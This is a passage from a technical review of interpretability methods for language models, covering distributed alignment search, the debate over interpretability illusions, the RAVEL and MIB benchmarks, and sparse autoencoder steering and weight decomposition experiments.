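small, with a smoothing term and a fixed total weight for each variable. This is an optimal transport problem, originally a way to find the cheapest plan for moving goods from one set of places to another. Parts whose effects resemble a variable's effects receive most of its weight. The researcher can swap those parts directly, or run DAS only in the places they point to.

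On the task of comparing two pairs, direct matching scored 99.3 per cent in 4 seconds, and DAS scored 99.7 per cent in 184 seconds. Chang and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to add four-digit binary numbers one column at a time. Matching alone found the carries with an average IIA of 93.6 per cent. DAS reached 99.1 per cent whether or not matching had first narrowed the search, but narrowing the search cut the time from 55 seconds to 15. On multiple-choice questions put to Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, narrowing the search cut the time from more than eight hours to 25 minutes and lowered the score from 89.6 to 87.5 per cent.

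Researchers can't tell from an intermediate score what is wrong with the proposed algorithm. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which the algorithm works. They draw a graph with one point for each input and link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. Then they look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the possible links are present.

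One experiment searched for variables in a model trained to compute (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃. At one location, a subspace for the final answer had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78 per cent. The inputs split into two groups, one where "o₁ AND o₂" was false and one where it was true, and interventions worked well between inputs in the same group. In the first group, the answer is o₃, so a subspace that held only o₃ could be mistaken for one that held the answer. This suggested adding "o₁ AND o₂" as a variable, and a second round revealed o₁.

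A high score within a group can also be trivial. Li and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for a variable representing the language spoken in a city and got an IIA of 14.3 per cent over all cities. Within the groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, the IIA was about 98 per cent. But swapping one English-speaking city for another shouldn't change the language, so a subspace with no effect would also score highly. They rightly treat this as a failure to find a general variable for language.

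### A sum found and a carry not found

Two 2026 searches for arithmetic variables had opposite results. In one, Feucht and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B separately for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. They had shown that the model computes 14 when it works out that "six months after August" is "February". Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping either input gave the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after the block, this success rate had fallen by about 80 points for the starting month and reached 100 per cent for the answer. The same change occurred at layer 18 with weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, so they suspected that all four tasks used one mechanism.

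They tested this by copying activations from sums into calendar questions. For example, copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should give February. Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

Someone who looked only at the representations might have guessed a different algorithm. Llama's activations for the names of months lie on a circle, so it could add six months by going halfway round. But at the position where the model works out its answer, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the inputs had combined. They found the sum n stored as several angles instead, each of the form

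360° × n/T

for periods T such as 2, 5 and 10. With T = 10, the sums 4, 14 and 24 all have the angle 144 degrees, so this angle records the last digit. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the block, which form groups that each handle one period. Changing the angles also changed the answers to calendar questions, though the researchers had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that the angles alone do not fully control the answer. This is still one of the better examples of going from a variable to the parts that compute it.

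*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) provides the negative case. Dalton looked for the carry in two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it worked through long additions in writing. Probes could read the carry from the activations. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to try to change it, with pairs of problems chosen so that the change would affect a single digit. For instance, 234 + 125 is 359, but inserting a false carry of 1 into the tens column should change the model's answer to 369.

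On 64 new pairs, the swap gave the complete predicted answer once for the earlier version (1.6 per cent) and eight times for the final one (12.5 per cent). Copying whole activations for the eight tokens before the calculation never worked, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't control the carry either.

### What a failed search can show

A failed search is evidence only that the chosen location has no linear subspace through which the proposed variable can be set, or that training couldn't find one. Dalton notes that the carry could be spread over many places, stored non-linearly, or located somewhere that wasn't searched, or that the training could have gone wrong. The model might also not use carries at all.

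The last possibility deserves more weight than it usually gets. A probe can learn to read a carry from any activation that contains the two digits below it, as BERT's subspace for "implies" contained two words. The angles in Llama also show that a model can add without working column by column, at least for small numbers. Alternatively, Olmo may take the carry from its own written working, and changing one activation would not change what is already written.

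A failure is more informative if the same method has succeeded where the answer is known. DAS found the carries almost perfectly in Chang and colleagues' recurrent network, but that network reads one column at a time and has to pass the carry on in a state of 16 numbers, which left few places where the carry could be stored. A closer comparison would be a transformer of Olmo's size that researchers had built or trained to use a carry at a known place. Dalton's result shows that reading a variable from a model is much easier than controlling it, but without that comparison it doesn't show that Olmo lacks a carry.

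A search can also succeed for several rival variables at once. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose a pronoun for someone already mentioned in the text, such as a technician called "they". A model might recall that pairing, repeat the most recent pronoun or follow a stereotype about the job. Boundless DAS found a subspace for each of these three possible mechanisms. However, the subspaces for pairing and stereotype behaved much alike on the test sets, so they are probably not two separate mechanisms. A weighted mixture of all three mechanisms accounted for 91 to 99.5 per cent of the models' choices, but Trinley and colleagues fitted it using swaps of whole activations, so this result is not evidence that the learned subspaces are separate.

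### The dispute over dormant pathways

DAS searches for any direction that produces the predicted answer, and that direction might do so in a way the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen with two directions in activation space. The first, called disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on later layers. The second, called dormant, would affect the output but hardly ever varies. Swapping along either direction alone does not change the output. Swapping along a direction halfway between them does, because the variation in the first direction moves the activation along the second.

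Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the output is the second coordinate. Copying the whole activation changes the output by 0. Swapping only along d = (1, 1)/√2 adds d(d·Δ) = (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output by 0.5. A researcher would think they had found the variable, although the network doesn't use the first coordinate.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their subspaces.

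The letter network from the discussion of causal abstraction supports the first point. Its neurons hold P + Q and P − Q, and its output depends only on the second. If a researcher tests the network only on inputs such as AABB and ABCD, where P and Q are equal, the first neuron varies without affecting the output, and the second stays constant. Swapping P changes both neurons by the same amount, so it fits the description of an illusion exactly. But P is a real variable of this network, which becomes clear after adding inputs such as AABC, where the second neuron does vary, so whether a direction is dormant depends on the inputs chosen.

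In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that copying only a learned subspace of an activation very often changes the output more than copying the entire activation. On a movie-review task, copying a single direction in the last activation of a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from two to nearly five.

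Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. For small changes, swapping along a unit vector d changes the output by about

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

where w describes how the output responds to each coordinate. If one splits the activation into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying everything. So one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pulls the other way. The largest possible effect is

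½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

and it occurs when d lies halfway between w and Δ.

In the AND network, for example, the right direction is at 20 degrees and w is at 45. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the direction at 20 degrees raises h₁ + h₂ by 1.28, as does copying both neurons. A direction at 32.5 degrees raises it by 1.35. Training on that pair alone would therefore favour the wrong direction, because the usual training objective keeps rewarding a more confident answer. A varied set of pairs helps, because with the same base and the source (1, 0), the direction at 32.5 degrees gives "false" where the algorithm predicts "true".

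When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from maximizing the effect to matching the size of the network's own, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend always reporting the effect of copying the whole activation for comparison. This is good advice when the algorithm predicts that the swap will produce the source's answer, as in their tasks. The comparison would mislead in the letter network, where AABB and ABCD have the same answer but swapping P alone between them should change the answer.

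Wu and colleagues correctly object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, but Makelov and colleagues have good reason to distrust a large effect. In practice, dormant pathways may be less of a problem than an objective that favors exaggerated effects.

### Activations outside the normal range

Swapping part of one activation into another may produce an activation unlike any the network normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If a network's activations for some category fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They also measured the distance between normal and altered activations for three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and found that all three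 moved activations away from their normal distribution.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the unusual part of the activation has no effect on later layers, it doesn't undermine claims about the output. But if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, the network may give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. It may also alter behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case of this problem, because movement along a dormant direction is by definition outside the normal range.

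As a correction, Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training objective that penalises swaps when they produce activations unlike the normal ones. In the Alpaca experiment, this penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal without lowering accuracy. A version that applies the penalty only to the directions carrying the variables also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues present the correction as a first step.

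The same idea helps check claims in the dispute over illusions. Swapping P from ABCD into AABB leaves the letter network's neurons at (1, −1), the same values they have on ABCC. The swap is therefore normal for the network, even though it looked dormant on a narrow set of inputs. But staying in the normal range can't be an absolute requirement, because if two variables always agree in real text, setting one without the other will produce an unusual activation however well the researcher has separated them.

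### Scores from tests chosen along the way

Even well-designed swaps can yield a misleading score if the researcher chooses the tests while watching the results. For example, the researcher might check the average after 100 swaps and again after 500, and stop when it looks good, or might notice a kind of input on which the explanation fails and test many more like it. In either case, the average cannot be treated as if it came from an ordinary random sample.

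Asiaee proposes a statistical remedy in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each should count. The true score is then

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where the input X and the intervention I are drawn at those rates, and Y is the result of one test, between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the average will be within

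√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points. For 64 swaps, as in Dalton's experiment, it is 17 points, so even the better Olmo result is unlikely to hide a true score above 30 per cent.

This guarantee doesn't allow repeated checking, because each look is another chance to be fooled. Asiaee's solution is to divide the permitted risk δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of

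δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

These shares add up to δ. Using δ_n in place of δ widens the margin to 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps, but the margins hold at every n at once, so the researcher can check the results after each swap and stop at any time. A more elaborate version, which accounts for how much the results vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

Hunting for failures requires one more correction. At each step, the researcher draws the next intervention from the stated rates with probability 1 − α, and from any preferred source with probability α. Each result then gets the weight

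w = Π(I)/q(I)

where Π(I) is the stated rate of that intervention and q(I) the rate at which it was actually drawn. Suppose that a troublesome kind of swap should make up 10 per cent of the tests, but that a researcher with α = 0.5 always picks it when free to choose. It then makes up 55 per cent of the sample, and each such result counts for only 0.18. The others count for 2. The weighted average estimates the original θ without bias, and since no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), a few results can't dominate it.

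The guarantee covers only the score. It doesn't establish that the researcher picked sensible inputs, that a swap stayed in the normal range, or that no other algorithm would do as well. For example, even if BERT's "implies" variable had a certified IIA of 99 per cent, its subspace would still contain two words.

### Variables that nobody has proposed

All these methods begin with a proposed variable, because the algorithm supplies the labels. HyperDAS needs a description of the concept, and PLOT needs a complete algorithm before it can match anything. Wu and colleagues noted about the Alpaca study that researchers can test only the causal models they think of. If Alpaca had compared prices in a way that none of the four proposed models described, the search would still have returned the best-fitting of the four, perhaps with a fairly high score.

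Bucketing comes closest to an exception, since it found two missing variables in the logic task. But the method supplied groups of inputs, and a person had to see that "o₁ AND o₂" distinguished them, which was easy in a task with three known ingredients. Li and colleagues describe their approach as a structured search within a chosen task and say it may work less well when several variables interact.

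In the calendar study, too, a perfect match for the output month did not reveal the sum used to compute it. Feucht and colleagues thought to look for an ordinary sum because four separate searches had led them to the same layer, and one of those searches happened to be about addition.

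## Experiments on changing one concept without changing others

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace that controls one variable, but researchers don't usually check what else that subspace controls. Checking this requires a task with several known concepts, so that researchers can change one and see whether the others change too. These experiments test the effects of changing a concept, but not the mechanisms that produce those effects.

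### A city's country and its other attributes

The standard test is *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024). It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For example, each of the 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain subspace holds a city's continent. Given "Paris is in the continent of", the model answers "Europe". Copying in the subspace's contents from a run on "Tokyo is a large city" should change the answer to "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

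Huang and colleagues turn this into three scores:

Cause = share of swaps that give the source's value, on questions about the target attribute

Iso = share of swaps that keep the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2

If swapping a "country" subspace made the model give the new country 70 per cent of the time, but the model kept the old language only 40 per cent of the time and the old continent 60 per cent, the Cause score would be 70. The Iso score would be 50, the average of 40 and 60, and the combined score would be 60, the average of Cause and Iso.

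A score of 60 is less impressive than it sounds. A subspace with no effect at all would have a Cause near 0 and an Iso of 100, for a combined score of about 50. So would a swap that always changed every attribute. The results for Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, look modest against that baseline:

| Method | Trained on | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | Swaps, for target and other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |
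| DAS | Swaps, for target only | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | Swaps, for target and other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Selected neurons | Swaps, for target only | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, then labels to pick features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Whole activation | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Activations, then labels to pick directions | 39.5 | 39.1 |

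The methods that learned from the results of swaps performed best. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced, ranked first because its training objective also penalises changes to the other attributes. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored slightly worse than a subspace with no effect would. It was small, with 16,384 features, and a classifier chose its features by how well they predicted an attribute, which doesn't guarantee that they control it.

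Swapping a larger subspace generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. Multi-task DAS got its good scores by swapping about 4 per cent of the dimensions. Its Iso for the country attribute rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so the attributes seem to become easier to separate as the model processes the name.

Some pairs of attributes remained entangled under every method. The methods separated language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model.

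This may not count against the model or the methods, though. RAVEL treats the attributes as separate facts, so the ideal result is a model that places Paris in Japan and still has its people speaking French. But if the model works out the language from the country, a clean change of country should also change the language, just as setting P in the letter network should change the output. A low Iso would then be evidence that one variable causes another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may be inseparable and regard this as information about how the model organises its knowledge.

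A method can also isolate an attribute by barely representing it. Multi-task DAS produced the subspace for a city's language that worked only within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Li and colleagues conclude that training had protected the other attributes by collapsing the language information. Papers should therefore always report the Cause and Iso scores separately, since their average can hide this problem.

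### A common benchmark

RAVEL compares methods on one kind of task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extends the comparison to circuits and to other causal variables. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It tests a model on a task only if the model answers correctly at least 75 per cent of the time.

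In the circuit track, a method ranks the network's connections by importance, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a difference between two answers' logits, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If k is the share of connections in the circuit, the two scores are

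CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD (circuit–model distance) rewards circuits that do it exactly as well as the full model, and its ideal value is 0.

The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each swap without running it. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the harder science questions, while random circuits scored about 0.7. However, a method can have a low CMD even if its smallest circuits fail. If its circuits recovered nothing until they contained 2 per cent of the connections, and everything from then on, its CMD would be only 0.02.

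Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check the rankings directly. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. The highest score was 0.81, and the method that did best overall scored 0.71. Patching every connection individually gave the best CMD for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, below the random ranking's 0.44. This method was slow and so was run on fewer examples, which may explain part of its low score. Even so, a circuit can closely reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right connections.

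### Sparse autoencoders against plain neurons

The causal-variable track is more relevant to whether concepts can be changed separately. In the multiple-choice task, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base labels its choices A, B, C and D, with D correct, and the source labels them R, K, W and P, with K correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base. Replacing the letter instead should make it answer K.

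The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for Gemma 2 2B at the best layer for each method:

| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Letter of the answer | 97 | 99 | 90 | 100 |
| City's continent | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| City's country | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| City's language | 70 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
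| Carry in addition | 35 | 43 | 44 | 35 |

DAS usually did best, as expected, because it is the only method that builds its directions from the proposed algorithm. Comparing neurons with SAE features is fairer, because the same procedure learned which of them to swap. The SAE features were no better than neurons overall, and on the position of the answer they did worse than swapping the whole activation. So the SAE gave no advantage in finding these variables, even when a learned procedure chose among its features. This is evidence against using SAEs to control a concept that a researcher already has in mind, but it is less relevant to using them to discover concepts that nobody has thought of.

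Copying whole activations scores high for some of these variables, which shows that they can be changed without being isolated. In a late layer the activation mostly carries the answer, so copying all of it also copies the letter. The city attributes are harder because half the questions ask about an attribute that should stay the same. A swap with no effect would again score about 50 per cent, so 67 per cent for the country is a weak result.

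The methods failed most clearly on the carry. On Gemma 2 2B every method was at chance, and on Llama 3.1 8B the best reached 65 per cent. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a carry or may store it non-linearly. Feucht and colleagues later found an ordinary sum in Llama, which makes the first explanation more likely for that model.

The benchmark also gave a more detailed account of how GPT-2 small picks a name. Mueller and colleagues divided the model's four S-inhibition heads between the two variables they carry, the position and the identity of the name to avoid. The best match assigned three heads to position and one to identity. DAS directions within the heads separated the variables better, lowering the mean squared error in the predicted logit difference from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity, though these errors are still large.

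Later entries improved some scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight circuit methods. One team averaged several importance scores and reached a CPR of 2.43 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the best overall method in the original benchmark. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits on average prefer the right answer 2.43 times as strongly as the model does, so a high CPR does not show that a circuit describes the model accurately. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Its CMD was about as good as the earlier best on most tasks but much worse on one, multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B (0.45 against 0.09).

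Only one team entered the causal-variable track, and it submitted two methods. Arad and colleagues attribute the gains to low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Those gains need a control, because Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to get perfect scores from untrained models.

### Four concepts in one sentence

*From Isolation to Entanglement*, by a different team with the same first author, examines side effects more closely. Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and in the science domain. They could also correlate concepts in the training data, for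 instance by making most of the science sentences positive.

They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, training several kinds of SAE on each, and began with correlations. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) finds the feature f̂_j that best tracks each concept z_j and averages the correlations ρ over n concepts:

MCC = (1/n) Σ_j ρ(f̂_j, z_j)

An MCC of 1 means every concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly. Simple probes trained on the labels did best until the correlation between two concepts reached 0.9. The best SAEs were usually Top-K SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of features active, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between texts.

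A second set of measures, DCI-ES, helps explain why the SAEs fell short of 1. It scores disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness. The disentanglement of feature i is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j R_ij log R_ij

where R_ij is the share of the feature's importance that goes to predicting concept j. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a feature that helps predict only tense scores 1, and one that helps equally with all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to a concept, and is high if a single feature does all the predicting. Informativeness asks whether a classifier can recover the concepts from the features at all, and explicitness whether a simple classifier is enough.

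The SAEs scored highly on everything except completeness. Most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could. These results suggest that steering by changing one feature might change its concept only slightly but should leave other concepts unchanged.

### Independence and selectivity

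To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the best-correlated feature for each value of each concept, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's last layer then measured how far each concept had moved. Writing E_ij for the size of the effect of feature i on concept value j, the two scores are

Independence of i = E_ii / Σ_j E_ji

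Selectivity of i = E_ii / Σ_j E_ij

where j runs over the values of the other concepts. Independence is high if other concepts' features leave this concept alone, and selectivity is high if this feature leaves other concepts alone. Both can exceed 1, and a score of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones put together.

The average scores were mostly well below 1. These are the results when the training data had a correlation of only 0.1 between two of the concepts:

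| SAE | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma 2 2B: independence | Gemma 2 2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The averages ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across all the sets, including a second set of SAEs trained with a correlation of 0.9. The best single concept or feature in each set scored between 0.36 and 1.67, so a few concepts were fairly separable. The stronger correlation did not consistently reduce separability.

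Because the scores add up all the side effects, they also depend on how many concepts the test includes. A feature for past tense can disturb nine other values. If its selectivity is 0.29, the side effects total about 3.4 times the intended effect. The average side effect on each value is then 38 per cent of the intended effect, which is still large for a feature that seemed to be about tense alone.

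Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen for their estimated influence on the output, because the feature that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. The effects grew larger and selectivity generally fell slightly, so the original choice of features doesn't seem to explain the side effects. Some of them may instead come from steering at five times the highest normal activation, which pushes the model far outside its usual range.

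### Effects that add up but still spread

Features might also interact, so that steering one changes the effect of steering another. Mueller and colleagues call two features disjoint if steering both has the same effect as steering each separately and adding the results. They compared these sums with the actual joint effects at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest normal activation. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

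This may seem to conflict with the low selectivity, but a small example shows that the two are compatible. Let feature a be the best one for sentiment and b the best one for tense, and suppose that

sentiment score = a + 0.8b

tense score = 1.5a + b

| Change | Sentiment | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a by 2 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Raise b by 2 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Raise both by 2 | +3.6 | +5.0 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, so the features are perfectly disjoint. But raising a to make a sentence more cheerful changes its tense more than its sentiment. The selectivity of a is 2/3, or 0.67, and the independence of sentiment is 2/1.6, or 1.25.

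Additivity is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are separated. Effects add along any linear path from features to output, however badly that path mixes the concepts. Additivity was almost guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders, because both the steering and the linear probe were at the last layer, where adding two vectors must add their effects. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, which worked at a middle layer. Anyone who has measured the side effects of each of their features can predict what a combination will do, which is useful even if none of the features is selective.

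### Making features orthogonal

If overlapping features cause side effects, an obvious remedy is to make them overlap less. Miller and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training of a Top-K SAE:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ + λ Σ_{j<k} ⟨f_j, f_k⟩²

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that sums the squared overlaps between all pairs of feature directions. To save time, each training step computed this penalty on 1,024 randomly chosen features.

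They then froze these directions, inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. Everything the later layers receive passes through the SAE. This experiment therefore changes the model to make its features more separate, and does not test whether the original model's features were already separate.

With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound implies that its root-mean-square size is at least about 0.02. That is small for one pair, but each feature can overlap with 65,535 others.

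Miller and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage. Suppose the activation is X = DZ, where Z lists the true strengths of d concepts and D has their unit-length directions as columns. The model reads the strengths back as DᵀX = GZ, where G = DᵀD is the table of overlaps. If there were no overlaps, G would be the identity matrix I and the reading would be exact. Now raise one concept by δ. Averaged over all the concepts, the expected squared gap between the ideal output probabilities and the model's is at most

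½‖A‖² ( E‖(G − I)Z‖² + δ²(d − 1)μ )

where A describes how concepts determine the output, ‖A‖ is the most it can stretch a vector, and μ is the average squared overlap between two features. The first term in the brackets is the error that exists before anyone intervenes. The second is the error that the intervention adds.

For the three directions in a plane from the discussion of superposition, each overlap is −0.5, so μ is 0.25 and the second term is 0.5δ². For Gemma's SAE, the Welch bound makes (d − 1)μ at least 27. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so at this size the theorem's bound probably guarantees very little. It also doesn't account for the SAE keeping only its 20 strongest features, which helps in practice by dropping most of the small overlaps. The theorem is better evidence that reducing overlap should help than of the size of the benefit.

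### Swapping names in word problems

For the main test, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for men's names and took 30 word problems about a man. They put each name into each problem, turned off that name's feature, and turned on the feature for one of the other 11 names, for 3,960 swaps in all. Ideally, the model would solve the problem correctly and use the new name throughout.

With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of the answers, compared with 62.2 per cent for a model with the same fine-tuning but no penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both cases, and the share of correct solutions was about the same. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, a stricter penalty also made the new name appear more often.

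In one case, researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that responds to words about aquariums. The problem asked how many pages Mike writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The model wrote about Aquaman instead of Mike but still got the right answer, 624.

Other measures of side effects were less clear. One measured how much of the original answer's wording survived the swap, in order. The score was 0.763 without a penalty and 0.773 with the strictest one, but only 0.746 and 0.730 with the two intermediate penalties. Swapping animals produced the right new animal 93.4 per cent of the time with the strictest penalty and 90.6 per cent without one, a much smaller gain than for names. The SAE also used only about two-thirds as many features under the strictest penalty, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer features that could interfere.

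The test is also easier than it looks. Mike's name has no bearing on the number of pages, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that the swap left the calculation alone. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this. A harder test would change the three-page letter to a five-page one and check that the answer becomes 1,040 while the name stays Mike.

### Whether orthogonal features are independent mechanisms

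Reducing overlap seems to make some swaps more reliable, but it doesn't make the features independent mechanisms. The theorem shows why, since it compares the model with an ideal output that depends on the concepts through A, and A can mix them in any way. In the sentiment and tense example, a and b could be orthogonal, which would make the bound zero, but raising a would still change the tense because the later layers use a for both.

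Features can have separate effects even when their directions aren't orthogonal. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 are 45 degrees apart. If later layers read the first feature with the vector (1, −1) and the second with (0, √2), changing one feature doesn't affect the reading of the other. This works for any set of features whose directions are linearly independent, but it can't work exactly for a dictionary with more features than dimensions.

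Selectivity depends on how the features' directions line up with the directions that later layers read. An orthogonality penalty controls only the angles between the features. Miller and colleagues' fine-tuning may have improved this alignment by letting the later layers adapt. Mueller and colleagues reached much the same view from their own results, warning that methods aiming for orthogonal features may not recover independent mechanisms. They suggest training for separate effects directly, as multi-task DAS does.

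### Known concepts, short texts and small models

All these tests can detect side effects only on labelled concepts. A feature that changed tense but none of Mueller and colleagues' other three concepts might also make the text more formal, and the scores wouldn't reflect it. RAVEL would likewise miss a swap that changed a city's population. A bad score is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, because one side effect shows that a feature isn't selective, and no list of concepts can rule out side effects on the concepts it omits.

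The texts are also short and artificial. Most benchmark questions have one- or two-word answers, and the sentences about voice and tense come from a grammar with a limited set of templates. Only the word problems require several sentences of output, where a small early disturbance could affect everything after it. MIB also excludes inputs the model gets wrong, which may be the cases an engineer most wants to fix.

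The largest model in these experiments has eight billion weights. Bigger models have more dimensions, so they may keep concepts further apart, or they may represent more concepts with just as much overlap. Results from models of this size can't show which happens.

Replacing Paris's country with Japan in one activation affects only a single run of the model, even if the swap changes no other concept. The weights that supplied "France" do not change, so they will supply it again on the next prompt about Paris.

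## Experiments that split the weights into components

To change a fact in a network's weights, such as which country Paris is in, an engineer would have to know which part of the weights supplies that fact and what else that part does. Some researchers have therefore begun to split the weights into components, hoping that each will be a single mechanism.

### Why look in the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a network's weights are the natural place to look for mechanisms, because training writes everything the network learns into them. The weights carry out the network's computations, and activations are the results. All the weights can be written as one long vector. They hypothesize that this vector is a sum of parameter components, which are vectors of the same length that each carry out one computation. For example, the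 knowledge that the sky is blue might involve many neurons in several layers but still correspond to a single component. Removing that component should change only the model's answers about the sky.

Decomposing the weights also helps with feature splitting, a problem with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. If a layer only rotates a plane, a transcoder could imitate it with a hundred features, one for each of a hundred input directions, and a larger transcoder could use a thousand. Both transcoders would be accurate and sparse, but the layer contains only one rotation. Parameter components have to add up to the layer's real weights, which makes it harder to introduce extra ones.

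### Three requirements

In January 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for components with three properties:

- **Faithfulness**: the components add up to the original weights. (This is narrower than the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns behaviour.)
- **Minimality**: the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
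- **Simplicity**: each involves as little machinery as possible. In practice, its matrices should have low rank, meaning that they act on few separate directions, and it should involve few layers.

All three requirements come from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best description of some data is the shortest. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long. Treating the whole network as one component would satisfy the first two requirements but explain nothing, and the simplicity requirement rules it out.

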